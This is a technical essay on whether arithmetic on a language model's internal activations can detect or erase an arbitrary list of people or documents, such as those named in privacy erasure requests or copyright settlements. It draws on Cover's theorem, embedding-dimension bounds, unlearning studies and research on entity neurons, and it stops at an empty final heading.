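# Can a Model's Internal Representations Isolate an Arbitrary List of People or Documents?

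## Targets defined by a list and targets defined by a meaning

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into long strings of numbers, transforms those numbers in a few dozen successive stages, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. Researchers can read and change the numbers at the intermediate stages. They use this access to control how a model handles a subject, for instance by checking whether a passage is about biology. The meaning of "biology" determines which new cases belong to the subject, so a reader can tell that a sentence about enzymes belongs without having seen it before. A set defined by a meaning in this way is a *concept target*.

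Other controls apply to a list that someone has chosen. A company may have to treat fifty people differently because they asked it to, or three hundred documents because a court order lists them. The members of such a set, called a *list target*, need not have anything in common except being on the list. It is an open question whether simple arithmetic on a model's internal numbers can pick out a list target without also picking out similar people or documents that aren't on the list.

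Suppose a model correctly answers questions about 1,000 people, and its operator must treat 50 of them differently. Each mention of a person produces a vector of 4,096 numbers inside the model. The 50 include a retired judge and a chemist. The other 950 include the judge's brother, who is also a lawyer, and a dentist with the same name as the chemist.

A formal definition of a concept can cover both kinds of target. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) treats a concept as any set of facts that a yes-or-no classifier picks out, and a lookup table of 50 names is such a classifier. The practical difference is whether a rule shorter than the list could pick out the same members. There are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 people out of 1,000, so specifying one choice takes about 282 bits of information, all of which the operator has to supply. Training on ordinary text gives a model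 internal structure for biology but none for whichever 50 people happened to write in last year.

### Where the lists come from

Lists of people come mostly from privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute, lets individuals demand that an organisation delete their personal data. The United Kingdom keeps its own version, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), which requires the organisation to act "without undue delay". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, sets out six grounds for erasure, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and five exceptions, such as freedom of expression, in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). An organisation can therefore have to delete one person's data but not that of someone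 with an almost identical career, because only one of them asked or only one had a valid ground.

Such lists tend to grow one name at a time. Regulators questioned 764 organisations of all kinds in 2025, and the EDPB found that most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. About 70% received fewer than ten a year.

The French privacy regulator, CNIL, states in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that the right extends to a trained model whenever someone could extract personal data from it, which is generally the case for large language models. CNIL weighs the request against the cost of meeting it. If a public figure asks to be removed from a language model that correctly describes their public offices, the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. If a claimant finds their insurance settlement in the output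 of an insurer's model, the developer must in principle offer a remedy. CNIL currently recognises two main remedies, retraining the model and filtering its output. For filters, it prefers general rules against personal data to a blacklist of the people who complained. It also warns developers that if unlearning techniques improve, they may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

In draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It suggests an opt-out list that applies before data collection. For sensitive data, such as health records, it adds that unlearning could one day replace filters or retraining if the algorithms can guarantee the deletion of specific data.

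Copyright disputes produce lists of works. In the US class action over pirated books that the AI company Anthropic downloaded, the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) defines the class using a "Works List". Fortune (2026) puts the settlement at $1.5 billion. The list has 482,460 books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*, and Anthropic must destroy the original and copied files, which are much easier to find and delete than whatever a model retains of them.

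German courts have dealt more directly with the model itself. In a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that a model which has memorised song lyrics contains a reproduction of them, as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports. The judgment concerned nine named lyrics and was not yet final at the time of that report. The same court later barred the music generator Suno from closely imitating six named songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. No musical property separates those six songs from thousands of other German songs.

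### Activations, directions and linear methods

A network's successive stages are its *layers*. An *activation* is the string of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input, here the 4,096 numbers at the end of a person's name. If those numbers are treated as coordinates, each mention of the judge is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Different sentences about the judge give slightly different points, which together form a small cloud.

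A *direction* is a vector in this space. We measure how far an activation h lies along a direction w by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, which gives a single number, w·h. All the points with the same value of w·h form a *hyperplane*, a flat boundary that divides the space in two, as a straight line divides a sheet of paper.

A *linear probe* is a classifier built on such a boundary. It computes the score w·h + b and outputs "yes" when the score is above zero. Training a probe means choosing the 4,096 entries of w and the constant b so that the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (David Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a probe that separates a network's activity patterns for pictures of cats from its patterns for other pictures. If the probe does this reliably, the network carries information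 about cats at the layer being probed. For a list, the *margin* is the lowest score of any listed person minus the highest score of any unlisted person. It measures how cleanly the probe separates the two groups. A negative margin means that no threshold on the score sorts everybody correctly.

Networks seem to use far more directions than they have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. Chalmers describes work on Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers re-expressed one layer's activations, each roughly 10,000 numbers, using 34 million candidate features, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed to have a meaning that people could recognise. A space of 10,000 dimensions can hold only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, so millions of the feature directions must overlap, and a change along one also shifts the readings along others.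 One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, but other bridges could also activate it.

A method is *linear* when it reads or changes activations only through weighted sums whose weights stay the same for every input. A probe computes w·h from an activation h. A projection removes the part of h that lies along w, replacing h with h − (w·h)w when w has length one. Steering adds a fixed *steering vector* v to every activation, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. (Mathematicians would call this operation affine, since it adds a constant.) A closed-form weight edit solves an equation once and adds the resulting matrix to one of the network's weight matrices. None of these operations includes a condition that applies it to some inputs and not others, so steering shifts the activations for the judge and the judge's brother by exactly the same amount unless something outside the operation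 first selects which inputs to steer. Gradient-based *unlearning*, the usual alternative, adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

The *forget set* is the data to remove, and the *retain set* is the data to preserve. Researchers often build both from invented people, such as fictitious authors, so that they know exactly what the model has learned. *Near neighbours* are unlisted items that resemble a listed one in meaning, name or internal representation, such as the judge's brother and the dentist. *Collateral damage* is any loss of knowledge or ability on items the intervention should have left alone.

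Collateral damage is easy to miss, because the retain set usually comes from a general-knowledge test that has little to do with the forget set. Rinberg and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model after each of eight unlearning methods, using 352,961 questions on Wikipedia topics at graded distances from a set of hazardous biology topics. All eight methods lowered accuracy most on topics near the target and less on topics further away. For a concept target, some of that loss is welcome, because anyone who wants a model to lose bioweapons knowledge will also want it to lose closely related facts. For a list target, the operator needs to preserve knowledge of anyone not on the list, however closely related. If the list includes a judge but not the judge's brother, the operator has no permission to remove what the model knows about the brother.

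### Detecting the list, erasing the label, erasing the knowledge

"Isolating" the 50 people can mean any of three tasks. Detection means telling from an activation whether the person mentioned is on the list. Label erasure means changing the activations so that no linear probe can recover this information. Knowledge erasure means making the model unable to answer questions about any of the 50, such as questions about the judge's career or the chemist's birthplace.

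A probe could flag all 50 people with no false alarms and the model could still recite the judge's career, because detecting information doesn't remove it. The probe's success also wouldn't show that the network uses membership in the list. Chalmers reports the standard objection that correlations are easy to find, and that researchers answer it by intervening. For example, in a network that played the board game Othello, they changed the activity that a probe read as a black tile on one square so that the probe read it as a white tile, and the network's moves changed accordingly. An arbitrary list gives little reason to expect such a result, because the label came from the operator's records and would not have helped the network in training.

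Label erasure can succeed and still leave the knowledge in place. One common method subtracts the average activation of the 950 from that of the 50 and treats the difference as the direction of membership. If the 50 were chosen at random, the two averages lie close together. The expected distance between them is about √(1/50 + 1/950), or 0.15, of a typical person's distance from the overall average. For a random list of 500, the figure falls to 0.06. Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Unlearning Under Imbalance* that steering scales badly to many identities, because the average of a growing forget set approaches the average of everybody. Deleting one such direction leaves 4,095 others, from which later layers can still compute the chemist's birthplace. Orsingher and colleagues also object that steering changes activations only while the operator applies it and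 leaves the knowledge in the weights.

Removing a model's knowledge of the people on a list can make it easier to tell who was on it. Orsingher and colleagues trained a model that handles both images and text on thousands of invented people. They compared it with a model retrained from scratch without half of the people in one group, men with right-wing politics. Such retraining is the ideal that unlearning methods try to match. Correct answers about the omitted men fell from 74.91% to 17.20%, while accuracy on everyone else barely changed. But a test for telling the omitted people from the others by the probabilities of the model's answers scored 65.09 on the retrained model, against 52.05 on the original. The researchers count the higher score as a success because it shows that the information about the men is gone, but for an operator who wants to keep the list secret it is a leak, because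 the gap in the model's knowledge reveals who was on it. CNIL sees the same danger in blacklist filters, which can change the pattern of outputs enough to expose the people who objected.

### Why a list offers nothing to generalise to

Researchers normally check a probe on examples held out of its training. If a biology probe works on unseen passages about fungi and kidneys, it has found something that the model computes for biology in general. This check doesn't work for an arbitrary list. Suppose a probe is trained on 40 of the 50 people, and the chemist is among the 10 held out. She shares nothing with the 40 that unlisted people don't also share, so the probe will flag her about as often as it flags an unlisted person. This would happen with any probe, because the list follows no rule that a probe could learn. A perfect score on the people used in training doesn't prove much either, because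 the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers and only 1,000 people to sort, so it can memorise the answers.

That leaves new mentions of the same 50 people, and false alarms. New mentions can differ a lot from the old ones. For example, the chemist's name may be misspelt, or the text may be in French. Even with a concept target, Rinberg and colleagues found much less forgetting on differently worded questions about the same topics than on the original test questions, so success on familiar wording is weak evidence of success on other wording.

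False alarms matter more as the number of unlisted people grows. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of them flags nine or ten of the 950. If the model represents a million people, the same rate produces about 10,000 false alarms, compared with 50 correct hits. Testing the probe on a random sample of strangers will also understate its error rate, because its mistakes are likely to fall on people like the brother and the dentist.

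Real lists are seldom perfectly arbitrary. Seven of the regulators in the EDPB's survey noticed that vulnerable people and their guardians made more than their share of erasure requests, and Orsingher and colleagues cite studies in which how much people valued privacy varied with wealth, education and place of residence. If 40 of the 50 were old and rich, a probe could do well on held-back members by detecting old, rich people, but it would also flag those who never requested erasure. A good score on held-back members should therefore make an operator suspect that the probe is detecting a shared trait. Orsingher and colleagues warn of a similar problem in unlearning, where a model that forgets many wealthy older people may start to associate old age with low net worth, including in people it has never seen.

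## How many arbitrary lists a hyperplane can separate

A probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can fit every possible list drawn from 1,000 people, but it can't fit every possible list drawn from a million. An exact formula gives the point where fitting starts to fail. The formula depends only on the number of people and the number of dimensions, so it applies even if the model has learned nothing about who is on the list.

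### Counting the separable lists

Researchers call the formula Cover's theorem, after a 1965 paper by the information theorist Thomas Cover, who had set out a proof a year earlier in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964). Take n points and mark each one as listed or unlisted. There are 2^n ways to do this, and a hyperplane can separate

L(n, D) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, D−1)]

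of them. Here D is the number of adjustable numbers in the boundary, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula assumes only that the points are in *general position*, which roughly means that they have no accidental alignments.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points gives either one or two separable labellings when a new point is added. It gives two if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through the point leaves one fewer adjustable number, so L(n, D−1) of the old labellings give two. Therefore L(n+1, D) = L(n, D) + L(n, D−1), and applying this repeatedly down to a single point gives the sum above.

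A straight line on a sheet of paper has three adjustable numbers, two weights and a constant. It can separate all 8 labellings of three points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, it fails on the two labellings that group opposite corners together. With six points, it can separate 32 of the 64 labellings, or half.

For the probe in the running example, D is 4,097. With up to 4,097 points, the sum equals 2^n, so every labelling is separable. At 8,194 points, exactly half are. The share drops sharply around that size, from about 98.5% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400 and less than one in 10^70 at 10,000. The running example has 1,000 people, far below the 4,097 limit, so a hyperplane can separate the operator's 50, or any other list drawn from the 1,000, from the rest.

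Points in a plane are in general position if no three of them lie on one line. If three did, no line could separate the middle point from the outer two. In 4,096 dimensions, points are in general position if no hyperplane passes through more than 4,096 of them. Random points satisfy this condition with probability one.

Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than random points do. If 100 directions carried all the variation among the 1,000 people, the probe would effectively have 101 adjustable numbers, with guaranteed success for only 101 people and even odds for 202. In practice, the other 3,996 directions may carry a little variation, in which case the points can still be in general position and the theorem still guarantees a boundary. But that boundary depends on tiny differences between people, and a new sentence about the judge may shift the judge's activation by more than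 those differences.

Sometimes no boundary can separate two people who share a name. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation at a name depends only on the name and the text before it. If a chemist and a dentist have the same name and the text before it is also the same, their activations there are identical, and no probe on those activations can flag one without the other.

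### One list and every list

Cover's formula counts all labellings equally, and in a typical labelling about half the points are on the list. Short lists are easier to separate, so a hyperplane may be able to separate a list of 50 people from the rest of a million even when it couldn't separate a random half of the million.

The number of dimensions needed also depends on whether the activations can be arranged to suit the list. If someone could arrange them after seeing the list, one dimension would be enough, with listed people at 1 and everyone else at 0. But training fixes the activations before anyone writes the list. An operator who doesn't know which 50 people will write in next year needs a single arrangement that works for every list of 50.

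Most research on this question comes from document search. Many search systems turn each document and each query into a vector, called an *embedding*, then return the k documents whose embeddings have the largest dot products with the query's. The query vector corresponds to a probe's direction w, and the k documents are the list. The question is then how many dimensions the embeddings need so that, for every set of k documents, some query vector returns that set.

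Without a margin, about 2k dimensions are enough to separate any k people or documents from the rest, however many there are. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) works through a 1985 construction by Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl. The construction gives each person a different number t and places them at the point (t, t², …, t^2k). A weighted sum of these coordinates plus a constant is a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k, which can cross zero up to 2k times. Each listed person needs at most two crossings, one on either side, so the polynomial can be positive at the k listed people and negative at everyone else. For example, 100 dimensions and a constant are enough for any list of 50 people, whether there are a thousand people in total or a billion.

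The separation may be too fine to use, because a tiny change in an activation could put a person on the wrong side. For 50 people out of 1,000, Bangachev and colleagues prove a lower limit on this construction's margin that is below 10^−330, smaller than any positive number in the standard 64-bit floating-point format.

### The dimensions that a margin requires

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated how many dimensions a usable margin requires. They give all vectors length one and write the margin as 2γ. If every list of k items out of n has at least this margin, then the number of dimensions d satisfies

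d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

The proof compares any two different lists, S and T. Some item i is on S but not T, and some item j is on T but not S. The direction for S scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the direction for T scores j above i by at least 2γ. Adding these inequalities shows that the dot product of the difference between the directions and the difference between the item vectors is at least 4γ. The item vectors have length one, so they differ by at most 2, and the directions must therefore be at least 2γ apart.

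We can put a ball of radius γ around the tip of each direction. Because the directions are at least 2γ apart, the balls don't overlap, and all of them fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the large ball can hold at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones. There is one small ball for each list, so C(n, k) is at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

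Weller and colleagues tabulate the result for γ = 0.1, which they describe as roughly standard for models in use. Lists of 100 items out of 10,000 need at least 233 dimensions, and lists of 1,000 out of a million need at least 3,296. A later result undermines these figures, which would otherwise seem a serious problem for models with a few thousand dimensions. Wang, Yin and colleagues show in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that the margin cannot exceed n/√(k(n−1)(n−k)) in any number of dimensions. This ceiling is about 1/√k when n is much larger than k. The table compares the bound of Weller and colleagues with this ceiling.

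| Items on each list | Items in total | Minimum dimensions for a margin of 0.2 | Largest margin possible in any number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 12 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 52 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 233 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,296 | 0.03 |

In the last two rows, a margin of 0.2 is impossible however many dimensions the model has, because lists longer than about 25 items can't all have a margin that large. For a margin of 0.02, the formula requires about 1,700 dimensions for lists of 1,000 items out of a million, well within the 4,096 of the running example.

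The margin can't exceed the distance between the average listed person and the average unlisted person. If a direction of length one places every listed person at least some distance above every unlisted person, it also places the listed average at least that far above the unlisted average. This limit applies to real activations as well as ideal ones. It is 0.15 for a random 50 people out of 1,000, as given earlier, and about 0.06 for 300 random documents out of a million.

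Near neighbours in activation space also limit the margin. If a judge is on the list and the judge's brother isn't, the margin can't exceed the distance between their activations, however well the probe separates everyone else.

Dimension is a mild constraint. Bangachev and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed to get close to the best possible margin for every list of k items out of n is proportional to k·log(n/k). For 50 people out of 1,000, this expression is about 150, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor. Random points are enough to achieve this with high probability.

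For a rough calculation, suppose each of a million people has a random vector of length one in 4,096 dimensions, and the probe's direction is the sum of the vectors for the 50 people on the list. Listed people then score about 1 and unlisted people about 0, with a standard deviation of about √(50/4,096), or 0.11. The highest unlisted score will be near 0.54 and the lowest listed score near 0.75, so a threshold between them sorts everyone correctly. Scaling the direction to length one reduces the gap from about 0.2 to 0.03. With 300 listed documents, the standard deviation grows to 0.27 and some unlisted documents score above 1, so the sum fails and the operator would have to fit the direction more carefully.

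### Free embeddings and the LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also measured how many dimensions an optimiser needs in practice. They gave every document and query its own vector, which gradient descent could move freely, without a language model. They included one query for each possible pair of documents, and added documents until training could no longer rank every query's pair first. With 4 dimensions the limit was 10 documents, with 20 it was 120, and with 45 it was 626. A cubic curve fitted to the results gives a predicted limit of about 250 million documents at 4,096 dimensions.

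These limits come more from the training method than from the geometry. Weller and colleagues used the InfoNCE loss, which scores each document relative to the others for the same query. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query and document as a separate yes-or-no decision. With this loss, training succeeded in close to 5 dimensions, the theoretical minimum for pairs, almost regardless of the number of documents.

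To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing just under 50 things the person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries has the form "who likes quokkas?" and exactly two correct answers. The answers all come from a group of 46 people and cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs, so LIMIT tests models on many arbitrary two-person lists.

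Promptriever, the best of the models that use one vector per text, returned only 18.9% of the correct people in its top 100 results. Google's Gemini Embeddings returned 10.0% and Alibaba's Qwen3 Embeddings 4.8%. BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, returned 93.6%. When Weller and colleagues removed everyone except the 46 people, Promptriever still put only 54.3% of the correct people in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that read all 46 profiles at once, answered every query correctly.

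Later tests confirmed the low scores but did not support the original explanation that the embeddings had too few dimensions. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that single-vector models again scored very poorly on LIMIT, while BM25, which matches words, did very well. But in *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026), the share of correct people in BM25's top two fell from 85.7% to 24.9% once the dataset included unlisted profiles with ambiguous wording. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT, since each query has two answers, while the failing models have hundreds or thousands. It attributes the failures to unfamiliar text and a mismatch between similarity of meaning and the exact matching that the queries require.

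In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to an operator's situation. They froze the document embeddings of existing models and trained a separate probe for each query, fitting a direction to the known correct documents. Across 20 datasets, the fitted directions recovered at least 95% of the correct documents on nearly all of them, even with a small 768-dimensional model and collections of several hundred thousand documents. The main exception was a dataset on COVID-19 research where the typical list had 529 documents, which suggests that long lists are harder to separate. Most lists in the 20 datasets contained documents relevant to a question, so they had a shared meaning that an operator's list may lack.

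Models that had to produce the direction from the query's text rarely recovered more than half of the correct documents. After training on some of the LIMIT queries, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fitted those queries perfectly but recovered only 6.8% of the correct people for new queries, although all 46 people had appeared in training. S and colleagues did better with similar training, which raised the share of correct people in the top ten from 1% to about 40%, but their model's score on an ordinary search benchmark fell by more than 40%.

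Wikum and colleagues prove that this kind of learning can be extremely hard. They construct a task in which a small network could map every query to a perfect direction, but any learner that has access only to averages over the data would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. An operator with one list and known labels avoids this difficulty. Fitting a single direction to fixed activations is a convex problem, so a standard algorithm will find a separating boundary if one exists.

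However, large numbers of unlisted items remain a problem. S and colleagues mixed a million unrelated passages into a small collection of scientific abstracts, and the share of correct documents in the top ten fell by about 20%. A probe that separates 50 people from 950 others may similarly fail on people who weren't in its training set.

### What a successful fit shows

Since a hyperplane can separate any list from a small enough group, researchers need a way to tell whether a probe has found something in the model or has memorised the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on labels that the model can't have learned. They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that identify parts of speech. For the *control task*, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the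 45 part-of-speech labels and kept that label in every sentence. If "dog" drew the label for adverbs, the probe had to label every "dog" an adverb. The probe could learn the task only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang call the difference the probe's *selectivity*, here 26.0 points. A multilayer probe, which passes the activations through a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra flexibility barely improved accuracy on real parts of speech but made the probe much better at memorising random labels. Limiting the multilayer probe to 10 internal units cut its score on random labels to 80.6% and left its score on real parts of speech almost unchanged.

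Hewitt and Liang wanted probes that fail on random labels, but someone who needs to detect a list target wants probes that succeed on them. "These 50 people" is a control task because the labels depend only on who each person is. A multilayer probe might recognise the list well, even though it would be a poor tool for studying grammar. The probe learns which people are on the list, but it relies on the model's representations to tell them apart. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe scored about 65% on the random labels, six points lower than on the first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to read which word is present.

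LIMIT works as a looser control of this kind for newer models, because its designers assigned the things that people like at random. Qwen3's perfect fit to the training queries and 6.8% on new ones show how little a fit to arbitrary pairs may reveal about what a model has learned. Even so, LIMIT is easier than an operator's list in one respect, since each profile states what the person likes. A model that keeps a separate vector for each word, and so can match words directly, found 99.8% of the correct people for new queries in the tests by Wikum and colleagues. Nothing in a text about the judge states that the judge is on the operator's list. (Lists of documents that a model trained on may be different, because training could leave a trace for a probe to find.)

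Separating the 50 from the 950 therefore proves very little about the model. If someone replaced each person's activation with 4,096 random numbers, a probe could fit the list just as well. The fit shows only that the activations differ from person to person in enough directions. Success on new mentions of the same people would show that the model represents each person consistently enough for the probe to recognise them. Whether it does depends on how models encode individuals.

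Fitting the training data also leaves open which side of the boundary other people fall on. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if one boundary that fits the training data puts it on the list and another leaves it off. With 1,000 people in general position in 4,096 dimensions, every new person is ambiguous. Even with 12,288 people and a labelling that happens to be separable, about half of new people would be. Cover's analysis doesn't account for the fact that training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the two groups, which may keep most new people off the list. That result would come from the training method, though, because either answer fits the data.

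An operator can adapt the control task to a real list by drawing several hundred random lists of 50 from the same 1,000 people and training a probe on each. If the real list has about the same margin as the random ones, its probe is probably relying on individual identities. If its margin is much larger, the probe is probably detecting a shared trait.

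## Whether single people and things have directions of their own

An operator could look for 50 separate detectors, one for each person, instead of one boundary around all 50. One detector would respond only to the judge, another only to the chemist, and the operator would flag any mention that set off any detector. The people on the list would then need nothing in common. This plan works only if the model represents each person distinctly enough for a detector to tell the judge from the judge's brother.

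### Telling one entity's mentions from another's

Researchers call a particular person, place, organisation or work an *entity*. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well five language models distinguish 7,877 entities. They used about 164,500 labelled sentences and recorded the activation at the last token (word or part of a word) of each name. Because the activation at a name can't reflect later text, they entered each sentence twice and used the name's second occurrence, which follows a full copy of the sentence.

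Sakata and colleagues scored the separation by averaging each entity's activations to find its central point, then assigning every mention to the nearest one. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, is high when mentions of the same entity are grouped together and mentions of other entities are kept out. In thousands of dimensions, even random vectors scored close to 1, because each vector pulls its own group's average towards itself. The researchers therefore kept only the 20 dimensions that best spread the entities apart, where this effect is small. The 4,096-dimensional version of Llama 2 still scored 0.90 on those 20 dimensions.

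Sakata and colleagues also trained a linear probe on 80% of the mentions to identify the entity, and it did about as well, with an F1 of about 0.9. The scores peaked about a fifth of the way through the network, at layers 6 to 8 of 32 in Llama 2. They tested the probe on new mentions of the same entities, as a list target requires, but an F1 of 0.9 means that it assigns roughly one mention in ten to the wrong entity.

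Several entities can share a name. In the bottom layer of Llama 2, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together. By layer 8, the model had combined the name with the surrounding text, and the two sets of mentions had separated. Across all the ambiguous names, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.87 between those layers.

For entities with several names, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.81, but it dropped to about 0.5 when the names looked very different, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. When Llama 2 was asked a question about an organisation under its different names, 71% of its answers agreed if the names were similar, but only 39% did if they were very different. An operator who removes the information a model retrieves about the chemist under her married name may therefore leave the information it retrieves under her maiden name.

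These results show that models can tell many individuals apart, but 7,877 entities in 20 dimensions have to share directions. Cover's formula implies that a hyperplane in 20 dimensions can divide 7,877 points into two groups in at most about 10^60 ways, while there are about 10^130 possible lists of 50. A hyperplane can therefore separate at most about one list in 10^70 from the remaining entities, even though the model distinguishes most of the individuals on it. An operator could also use the other 4,076 dimensions, but a boundary that relies on them may fail on new sentences.

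The probe also identifies entities by comparing them with one another, computing 7,877 scores for each mention and picking the highest. Suppose the judge's activation lies midway between the chemist's and the brother's. The judge's score can be the highest of the three, but no single threshold along the line between the chemist and the brother separates the judge from both. An operator who copied this method would need directions for unlisted people as well as for the 50. The method also can't reveal confusion with people outside the dataset. Sakata and colleagues give the example of a model that confuses Barack Obama with Michelle Obama, which no test can detect if it includes only one of them.

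### Entity cells

The model might already contain a detector. Each layer has thousands of *neurons*. A neuron computes one number from the activation it receives, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the activation that the layer passes on. If a neuron responded only to the chemist, its number would indicate whether she was present, and changing that number might change what the model recalls about her.

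Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", each of which responds to a single person or thing. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for an equivalent in seven language models and called the candidates *entity cells*. They chose 200 popular entities: 82 places, 48 people (including gods such as Thor), 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films. They put each name into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's value, *a*, at the last token of the name.

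Some neurons vary much more than others, so they first standardised each value as z = (a − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts. They then gave each neuron a stability score for the entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z).

A neuron whose z averages 10 scores 50 if the standard deviation is 2, and 20 if it is 5. The top-scoring neuron, out of about half a million in Qwen2.5-7B, became the candidate cell. A neuron that responds strongly and steadily to one entity scores highly even if it responds similarly to others. Yona and colleagues also used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron could score highly because two readings happened to agree.

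In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top cells were in layers 0–5 of 28, although the search covered every layer. Cells this early may not distinguish people who share a name. In Llama 2, the two Georgias were still mixed at the lowest layer and separated only several layers later. If Qwen behaves similarly, some of its entity cells may respond before the layers that resolve whom the name refers to.

To test whether the cells matter, Yona and colleagues multiplied the value of each by a negative number. At a multiplier of −3, a measure of what the model recalled about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, the negative multiplier substantially reduced recall of the matched entity, and the model kept working normally.

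People passed less often than other entities, with 26 of 48 passing (54%) compared with 105 of 152 (69%). The cells for Abraham Lincoln and Michael Jackson passed, and those for George Washington and Mark Twain failed. If an operator's 50 people passed at the same rate as these celebrities, suppression would work for about 27 of them.

Yona and colleagues take the suppression results as evidence that the model depends on these neurons. But a multiplier of −3 reverses and triples a neuron's usual output, which could disrupt recall even if other neurons normally supply the same information. A multiplier of zero, which only silences the neuron, would better test whether the model depends on it.

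Yona and colleagues also tested whether a single neuron could supply the model's knowledge of an entity. They took questions about the 131 entities and replaced each name with the letter X. At the X, they inserted an average of many entities' activations, then set one neuron to the value it takes for the missing entity. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. With the real name in place, the model got 109 of 262 questions right. On those 109, setting the entity's own neuron restored 63.3% of the answers, compared with 1.8% for the average activation alone and 1.8% for another entity's neuron. Using more neurons helped little, since 41 of 79 entities passed with one neuron and 42 with a larger set. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may inflate the result.

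The effects were much weaker in other model families. The table uses a stricter injection test, in which up to five neurons must beat both controls and bring the probability of the correct answer to at least 30% of its level with the real name.

| Model | Entities that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of these, entities that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
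| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing the target's cell also reduced recall of the control entity. Qwen2.5-7B used the same top cell for most misspellings of "Barack Obama" and for "Paris" in several scripts, but the other four models in the table kept the same cell in only 30–50% of such tests. Training Qwen further to follow instructions left 190 of the 200 top cells unchanged, so a map of cells might still be usable after an ordinary update.

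### Cells that two entities share

Trump is an easy control for Obama, because the two have different names. A harder test would suppress Obama's cell and ask about Michelle Obama. In the full list of cells that Yona and colleagues published, three pairs of entities with overlapping names have the same top neuron: Troy and Helen of Troy, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Suppressing Obama's cell might therefore affect answers about Michelle Obama too.

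In all three pairs the names end in the same word. Yona and colleagues read the neurons at the end of the name, so the shared neurons may respond partly to that word. Names with a word in common don't always share neurons, though. Mexico and New Mexico have different ones, as do Jesus and "Jesus in Islam".

Madrid and Atlético de Madrid both passed the suppression test. Since they have the same cell, suppressing it to make the model forget the club also makes it forget the city. A cell can therefore pass a test for effects on one entity while damaging a near neighbour that the test didn't include. The judge and the judge's brother have the same surname, so they are at risk of the same overlap. (Facts stored in a model's weights can overlap too, which complicates attempts to edit them one at a time.)

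### Features and neurons for named individuals

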